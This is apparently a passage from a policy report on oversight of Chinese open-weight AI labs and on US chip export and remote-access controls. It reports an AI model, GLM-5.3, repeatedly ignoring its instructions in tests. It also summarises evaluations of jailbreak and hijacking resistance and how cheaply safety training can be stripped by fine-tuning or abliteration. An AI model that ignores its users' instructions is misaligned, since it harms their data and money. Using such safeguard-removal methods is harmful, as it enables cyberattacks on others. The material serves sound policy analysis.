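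Identity checks for uploaders would make a suspension much harder to escape. If a third party issued Friedman and Resnick's certified pseudonyms, Hugging Face would not need to learn who the uploaders were. Some uploaders would move their models to a host that didn't check identities, and the checks would deter some honest researchers who have reason to fear their own governments. Limiting the checks to people who upload altered versions of the most capable models would spare most of these researchers, but Hugging Face would first have to decide which models count as the most capable.

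## Foreign open-weight labs under outside testing and public grading

A pseudonymous developer whom Hugging Face suspends may lose little more than some followers, but the companies whose models these developers alter have far more at stake. Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the company's market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to about $65 billion in July.

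The other leading Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), and they are just as easy to identify. Western regulators have little direct power over what these companies release from China, but outsiders can test their models and publish the results. If concern for reputation can make developers more careful without a regulator, it has a good chance of working on companies like these.

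### Chinese rules

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behavior. A lab could follow these measures and still publish a model that helps people break into computers.

Other guidance deals with open models more directly but is only advice. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Officials can ask for more than the written rules require, as they seem to have done when the commerce ministry called in three companies to discuss limits on their most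 advanced models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. It wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and that the institute also sent each company a survey.

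The highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index was a C+, which went to Anthropic with 2.66 points out of 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek got an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek and Z.ai received grades in the D range and Alibaba a D−, according to *Your favorite AI tool barely scraped by this safety review*.

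| Lab | Models | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM | D range | Above F, but below 2.01 points | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen | D− | Above F, but below 2.01 points | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | D range | F | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Not graded | Not graded | Not included |

DeepSeek's fall to an F doesn't necessarily mean it became less careful. The panel shrank from eight members in December to seven in July, and reviewers who work mostly from documents may also judge a company by how little it publishes. Alibaba had the lowest grade in December, then overtook DeepSeek without answering the survey. Moonshot had no grade, although its Kimi K3 was better at hacking that July than Z.ai's best model.

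A company can improve its grade by publishing a policy without testing its models any more than before, and a company that tests thoroughly in private could get little credit for it. eWeek rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

The clearest response from a Chinese lab came from Z.ai. In December, all five of the lower-ranked companies, including the three Chinese ones, had received an F for existential safety, which concerns AI that might threaten human survival (Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) lists the grades by area). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for such risks, and Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the next survey. The prospect of a grade may have persuaded Z.ai to explain itself to outsiders, but neither the plan nor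 the survey required it to delay a model.

### Tests that need no permission

The American government can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. A port inspector can similarly board a foreign ship without the flag state's consent, but can also detain it, while CAISI could only publish its findings.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Its safeguards gave mixed results:

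- CAISI made 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- On ten tasks that involved building an exploit, meaning a working attack on a software flaw, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.
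- No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to make a user's AI agent work against the user.

GLM-5.2 protected its own users from hijacking fairly well but did nothing to stop them from building exploits to use on other people. One model can't establish a general pattern, but one would expect this result if paying customers had more influence than outsiders. Z.ai had published no results for hijacking, safeguards or hacking ability.

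Testing a model before its weights are public is harder. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK's AISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

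Moonshot had four days to respond before its planned release date. The release apparently went ahead, since MacCarthy was calling Kimi K3 an open-weight model by August 13. The assessment may even have reassured the company, since it found Kimi K3 well behind the American leaders. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

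### Four tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, attracted much more attention. CAISI published an assessment on September 17, 2026, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model built a working browser exploit in 12 percent of attempts. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

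Anthropic sells a competing product, so it benefits from this comparison. It can also screen requests to Claude, which no developer can do for a downloaded model. But testers with less to gain also found that the model was good at hacking. Irregular, an AI security company, reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

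The results of all four tests came out after Z.ai had published the weights, too late to stop the release. Companies could still take them as a warning to fix their software, and the results might affect how Z.ai handles its next model.

The results may also have been good for business. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, advertises that the model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation, and the Japanese government's testers reached a similar conclusion. Those gains would probably appeal to security companies choosing a model, but also to criminals. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

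### Why Z.ai waited two weeks

The best evidence that a Chinese lab changed its conduct is Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. In Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the announcement, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, says he knows of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai also published hacking ability scores for GLM-5.3, which it had not done for GLM-5.2.

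Z.ai's reasons for doing this are less clear. According to its model card, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. Both may be true, but if Z.ai did train the model this way, it should have expected at least some improvement. Beijing's interest in limits on advanced models may also have made Z.ai more cautious.

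American labs seem to have influenced how Z.ai handled the release. In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model, to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's announcement echoed Glasswing's language in promising to expand access "through a consistent and responsible process". Z.ai was presenting GLM-5.3 as a rival to Anthropic's restricted models, so it had a reason to copy some of Anthropic's caution. Delaying a release for safety is also a fairly cheap way to advertise to customers that a model is powerful.

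But the delay was much shorter than Anthropic's restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary and OpenAI's and Anthropic's as permanent, because both American companies require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing gave defenders about a five-month head start and helped them find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Z.ai's partners had two weeks, and many organizations take longer to install a fix.

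Most of the protections that Z.ai announced could not be relied on after the release either. It had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but users could undo that training. It had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and promised to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, but these measures worked only on its own service.

Z.ai defended the release on safety grounds, arguing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and that small security teams and open-source developers need the same tools as large companies. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models declined to help.

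The argument has some force, and Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit. But it supports access for defenders more than it supports unrestricted weights after two weeks. It also makes reputational pressure harder to apply. Merchants agreed that stealing cargo was wrong, whereas Z.ai can tell its critics that withholding GLM-5.3 would have been irresponsible, and many developers would agree.

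### A framework for open-weight models

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for deciding when to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues, five from Concordia and three from Z.ai, want developers to weigh four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They then place the model in one of three zones:

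- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, or limit it to vetted researchers or an online service.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line, such as a defined level of ability in cyberattacks or biology, and the developer suspends the release.

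The framework is more demanding than a test of how often a model refuses. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release, for example by fine-tuning them to be harmful, and to judge each model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

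The framework treats filtering dangerous material out of the training data as much more durable than adding safeguards afterwards, because a user cannot reactivate a skill the model never learned. Z.ai had done nearly the opposite a few months earlier when it gave GLM-5.3 extra practice at finding security flaws. Filtering would be difficult in this case, since much of what helps a model attack software also helps it repair software. But by the framework's reasoning, the safeguards Z.ai strengthened in August were a weak form of protection.

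Tse and colleagues nevertheless present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. They say Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't say which zone the model fell into or what the evaluations found. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, so this is partly the company's judgement of itself.

It's also unclear how the framework would have classified GLM-5.3. The framework recommends the strictest checks, including an outside audit, for models that exceed the best closed ones. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into attacks, it reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78 percent for Mythos 5. A developer could justify either getting an audit or skipping it, depending on which test it cited. Tse and colleagues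 leave such decisions to "holistic judgment".

The framework makes recommendations but does not commit Z.ai to following them. Z.ai had earlier been the first of its Chinese peers to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the blog post *I monitored Chinese AI model for bias*. Companies that signed this international pledge in 2024 agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to release models whose risks they could not keep below those levels. In December 2025, Z.ai was still developing its plan for existential risks. The new framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control over AI because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse.

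DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 goes further in one respect, by setting out what the company must do before a release. It came five months after DeepSeek's F, but the grade may not have prompted it, because DeepSeek had ignored the institute's survey and the Chinese government was tightening its own controls meanwhile. The policy is also too new for anyone to know whether DeepSeek will withhold a model because of it.

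### Who would punish a bad result?

Thanks to government testers and journalists, anyone interested will very likely learn about weak safeguards in a well-known Chinese model. It is unclear whether anyone will then stop dealing with the lab, as merchants did with a known cheat.

Customers mostly care about performance and price rather than safety. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.3 could detect software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for roughly a seventh of the price (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*). Its main reservation was how much the results varied. Graphistry, another security company, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the level of the best closed models. Such customers may find a model that readily writes exploits more useful than one that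 refuses.

In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. This finding could worry customers more, because a company whose AI agent ignores instructions may lose its own data or money. Z.ai therefore has a commercial reason to fix the problem, and would have one even if Irregular had published nothing.

Investors have shown little sign of concern about poor safety grades. Z.ai had a grade in the D range when it went public, and its market value then grew about ninefold in six months. The shares might have risen even faster with a better grade, but safety grades seem unlikely to have had much influence on a price that rose so far. Investors would probably pay attention if a bad test result led a government or a large customer to stop buying from a lab.

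Cloud companies could refuse to offer a model that did badly. CAISI notes that third parties already host Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models on their own servers. But GLM-5.3's MIT licence lets any company do this without paying Z.ai, so if a cloud company dropped the model, the lab would lose some users and attention but not necessarily any income. The cloud company's competitors could also offer the same model immediately.

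Researchers seem to have the most influence on Z.ai, though there is little they can take away from it. The company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and let its employees join Concordia in writing a framework that drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai and comments from Western specialists. It apparently wants other researchers to regard it as responsible, which gives them some say over what it publishes about safety and perhaps over how it stages a release. But when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, Z.ai still released the weights.

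### Safety tests as a condition of selling in America

MacCarthy's plan would give safety tests consequences by requiring developers to comply with American safety protocols before offering any model in the United States. He argues that China would then have more reason to cooperate on AI risks, because its companies' access to American customers would depend on compliance.

One objection is that a lab doesn't need a market for a model it gives away. Z.ai can post a model's weights on a website in China, and Americans can download them even if Z.ai sells nothing in the United States.

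But giving away weights is only part of Z.ai's business. Its revenue had doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. By July 2026 investors were valuing the company at about 600 times that amount. Even if revenue kept doubling, it would not pass $1 billion until 2029, so the share price depends on customers Z.ai doesn't have yet. Losing the chance to sell to American companies could therefore hurt it badly, even if it earns little from them now.

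How much MacCarthy's condition would hurt Z.ai depends on whether Americans were ever going to pay for its online service. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said they rejected it. If they continue to, the condition would mostly hurt American companies that run Chinese models themselves or rent them from American hosts. Those companies could lose a cheap product, while Z.ai might lose mainly popularity. But if Z.ai is counting on winning Americans over, the threat is much stronger.

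MacCarthy would also have to decide which version of a model the government should test. If it tested GLM-5.3 with safeguards in place, Z.ai could strengthen them until the model passed, and Audnai could then remove them. If it tested the model without safeguards, as Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights, the most capable open-weight models might never pass, and the condition would come close to the general ban MacCarthy opposes.

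He answers a similar objection by saying that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs (distillation). He therefore thinks that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because someone could remove them. This is a good argument for requiring Z.ai to try to include safeguards, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a model can be with its safeguards removed before the government should refuse it.

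A compromise would be to test both versions and set a separate limit for each. The limit for the stripped version could cover only the most dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with making a pathogen, so that most open-weight models would pass. CAISI can already run such tests on its own servers once the weights are public. To test a model earlier, it would need the lab's cooperation, and access to the American market is one of the few things the government could offer in return.

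### Cutting labs off from stronger models

American labs can also refuse to serve their Chinese competitors. A lab that wants to distil a rival's model must send it many questions and collect the answers. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against this are slowing Chinese releases, as The News International reported, the loss of access has hurt Chinese labs more directly than any safety grade.

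The restrictions were mainly meant to protect the American companies' investment in their models. American officials were also more concerned about suspected copying than about what the published models might help people do. According to MacCarthy, they suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and an industry campaign against the idea followed.

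People outside the industry may still benefit, because distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. Stopping it could delay dangerous open-weight models and give defenders more time. But such a delay affects careful and careless labs alike. A lab that copied American outputs would be cut off even if it tested its model thoroughly before release, while a lab that published a dangerous model would keep its access as long as it had not copied anything.

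OpenAI and Anthropic could change this by making access depend on safety as well, for instance by serving only labs that let outsiders test their models before releasing the weights. They would have to allow some use by companies they now suspect of copying them, and they would need a way to detect accounts opened under other names. A lab that no longer needed American models could ignore the offer.

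## Chips and rented computing power: the US attempt to control supply

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse to serve a Chinese lab, but the lab can still train its own models if it has enough chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the US government has some legal power over nearly all of these companies. It uses this power mainly to keep China behind in AI, and a Chinese lab that tests its models carefully gets no easier access to chips than one that doesn't.

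### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that labs use to train large models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies supply nearly all of the fast memory they need. Unlike the spammers who lost McColo, a lab that can't get Nvidia's chips has few good alternatives.

American export law covers many chips that never pass through the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, it can cover a chip from a Taiwanese factory because the chip's makers used American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a set of worldwide controls from January 2025, contained a version of this provision for AI chips. The government has since abandoned most of those controls but kept the provision's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS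 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law still applies after a chip's first sale, so a company may need another licence to send it to a different country or transfer it to a new owner in the same country.

Large collections of chips are also concentrated in a few places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries had public cloud sites that offered GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. A government that wants to watch large training runs therefore has fairly few places to look.

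### Renting instead of buying

Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Neither measure stopped Chinese labs from renting access to the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through a cloud service, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A lab in Beijing could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia without anyone exporting anything to it. Comparing chips with missiles in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, said a company doesn't need to have the chips in its basement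 because "you can dial in remotely".

Until January 2026 the US government normally refused licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this restriction, committing the government to considering each application on its merits if the seller met several conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and the seller had to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

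These checks are hard to carry out inside China. Buyers can move chips after import or hide behind shell companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), and it is often unclear whether a Chinese company's work is commercial or military.

The January policy kept the near-automatic refusal for Chinese companies outside China, so on paper a Chinese lab had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

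### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought much of the rental market under export controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials decide on each application individually.

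"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one takes the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the number of bits in each of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of those would reach the limit. Leading American labs have clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

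Morrison Foerster, a law firm, explains several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres:** An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The limit applies to the total if a network joins the sites so that they share work and data as a single system.
- **Changes of use:** A data centre may have bought its chips to serve European customers. If it later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in the original sale.
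- **Foreign equipment:** A controlled chip still counts after a foreign manufacturer has built it into its own server, however small a part of the server's value it represents.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions" and risk losing their supply of new chips.

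The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the government thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt. The exemption requires monthly reports on the shipments, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

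### What lawyers and critics dispute

The new rule's treatment of past deals may cause the most legal trouble. For years the government had told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule nevertheless makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies. A cloud company that relied on the old advice could now fear an investigation. The new licence requirement applies to supplying the chips and not to every act of renting, so the change is only a partial reversal.

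The definition of linked data centres is also ambiguous. It clearly covers an operator that runs four neighbouring buildings as one cluster, but it may not cover a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies and connects them itself. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to ask the government to clarify such points, but the rule is already in force because the Commerce Department used a procedure that lets it take comments after a rule takes effect.

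Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the government for publishing no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five. It also expresses doubt that more licences will help much if the Bureau of Industry and Security can't enforce those it already requires. The bureau did not write the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen that happen.

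### How Chinese companies have obtained chips

Smuggling is the best-documented route because it sometimes leads to prosecutions. Gomes describes a network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or seven times the new limit on rentals.

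Nobody knows how much smuggling the authorities miss. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how poor the evidence is, but even the lowest figure is about twice the number of chips in the prosecuted case.

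Chinese companies may have acquired more chips by buying them openly through foreign subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports claims that they obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way because the bureau wasn't enforcing its rules. Tolomia (2026) reports that the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 that such sales need a licence, and that a spokesperson said the requirement had existed since 2023. If both accounts are correct, the government left the requirement largely unenforced for two and a half years.

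Chip shipments to Malaysia rose by 366 percent as the authorities began to crack down on smuggling in 2025. Tom's Hardware suggests that purchases by Chinese subsidiaries could explain the increase. It's a plausible case of displacement, but American cloud companies were also building data centres in Malaysia then, so the figure doesn't show how many of the chips served Chinese users. The article also mentions reports of engineers who carried suitcases full of storage drives out of China, then trained models on servers they had rented abroad.

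Rental and resale can also overlap. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. The November rule, which doesn't mention Megaspeed, requires data centres and exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. That sort of check might have exposed a front company earlier.

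The controls appear to slow Chinese labs down. Limits on overseas data centres, for example, reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Gomes draws the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 that rivalled leading American systems despite the export controls. But DeepSeek built R1 from a model it had trained on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limits, and the US didn't restrict the H800 until late 2023. R1 therefore shows that the early controls had a large gap, but it is weaker evidence of what a lab could do under the current ones.

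### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would make smuggling easier to detect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill's enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted, which could be a physical inspection or a feature of the chip or its software. Companies would also have to report signs of diversion or tampering.

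One option is for the chip to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer. The chip also needs a secret key that no other machine has, or any computer in Singapore could answer for it.

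The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

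Rehman's main complaints are that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, and that its deadlines are too generous. The bill gives the government a year for the first requirement, up from 180 days in an earlier draft. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes.

In early December 2026 the bill had still not been added to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members want these measures included in the defence bill.

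Location checks would not prevent rentals, because a chip in Malaysia would pass no matter who was using it. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Such a licence could at least depend on who the operator is.

### Removing safeguards takes very little computing power

These measures concern hundreds or thousands of chips. A developer like Audnai, who altered GLM-5.3, works on a completely different scale.

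Training a language model takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

operations, where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations each, which brings the total to six.

Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (3×10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or 1.8×10¹⁸ operations. An H100 running at a realistic speed, about 40 percent of its maximum, performs 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would finish in 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that leading labs had reached by 2025, would take 760 such chips more than ten years.

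| Job | Operations | Time on one H100 | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 30 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 1.8×10¹⁸ | 75 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Fine-tuning 320 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, on 10 million tokens | 1.9×10¹⁹ | 13 hours | 1 minute |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 260 years | 4 months |
| A leading lab's training run in 2025 | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years | 10 years |

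The one-chip times are only for comparing amounts of work, since the larger models don't fit in a single chip's memory. A hobbyist would use several chips for a shorter time, or train a small add-on like the LoRAs on Civitai. The GLM-5.3 figure is probably too high, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and the table counts only those 37 billion.

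Ten million tokens is also more than enough to remove safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Abliteration needs even less, because it edits the weights directly without further training. Running an altered GLM-5.3 at full precision takes perhaps a dozen H100s. All of these activities would fall below any threshold designed for training runs.

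The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. Gomes points out that the Act presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but someone who modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest using a third of the original training compute as the test of significance. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is almost two million times the compute needed for the fine-tuning job in the first row of the table.

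The table also shows that the American limit on rentals is looser than it appears. The rule limits how much computing power a data centre provides at once but not for how long. A Chinese lab that rented 750 H100s for half a year could in principle train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open-weight models when DeepSeek published it in December 2024. The lab would need more time for experiments and failed attempts, and a model of that quality is no longer close to the frontier. The rule therefore mainly slows down the largest projects, and a lab can still train a fairly capable model without a licence.

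### Training over the internet

A developer who can't get 10,000 chips in one place might try to use a few in each of a thousand places, but communication between them would be slow. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the text, and after every step all the groups exchange their proposed corrections to the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a set of corrections is about 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 160 seconds, while the calculation itself may take only a few seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

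In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) found a way for sites to communicate much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies, use that average to update the shared starting model, and train again from there. In tests with eight groups of chips, the finished model was about as good as one from ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, the sites would wait 160 seconds once every 500 steps instead of after every step.

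Developers can also compress what they send. The company Prime Intellect used both methods in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents. The sites exchanged corrections every 100 steps and used 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which cut communication by a factor of about 400. Later methods send only the few percent of corrections that matter most.

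In March 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, described its training run as the largest collaborative one over the internet so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission. Training the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8×10²³ operations by the formula above. That is about 1/200 of a 10²⁶-operation run, and 760 H100s in a single data centre could have done it in under three weeks.

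In *How Far Can Decentralized Training over the Internet Scale?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Sevilla (2025) estimated that decentralized training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. That seems unlikely, because growth from a tiny base is easy and later growth would need many more owners of expensive hardware to take part. DiLoCo also requires each site to hold a full copy of the model, so ordinary home computers can't help train a large one.

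Training over the internet is therefore currently a poor way to build a frontier model. It could be more useful to a lab that wants to combine chips from several clouds while staying under the American limit at each. The definition of linked data centres might cover this, but the licence requirement applies only to someone who knows about the prohibited use, and an operator may not know that its customer is also renting elsewhere. A volunteer network like Covenant's would be even harder to regulate, since its members may live anywhere and each contributes only a few servers.

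### A control without a safety condition

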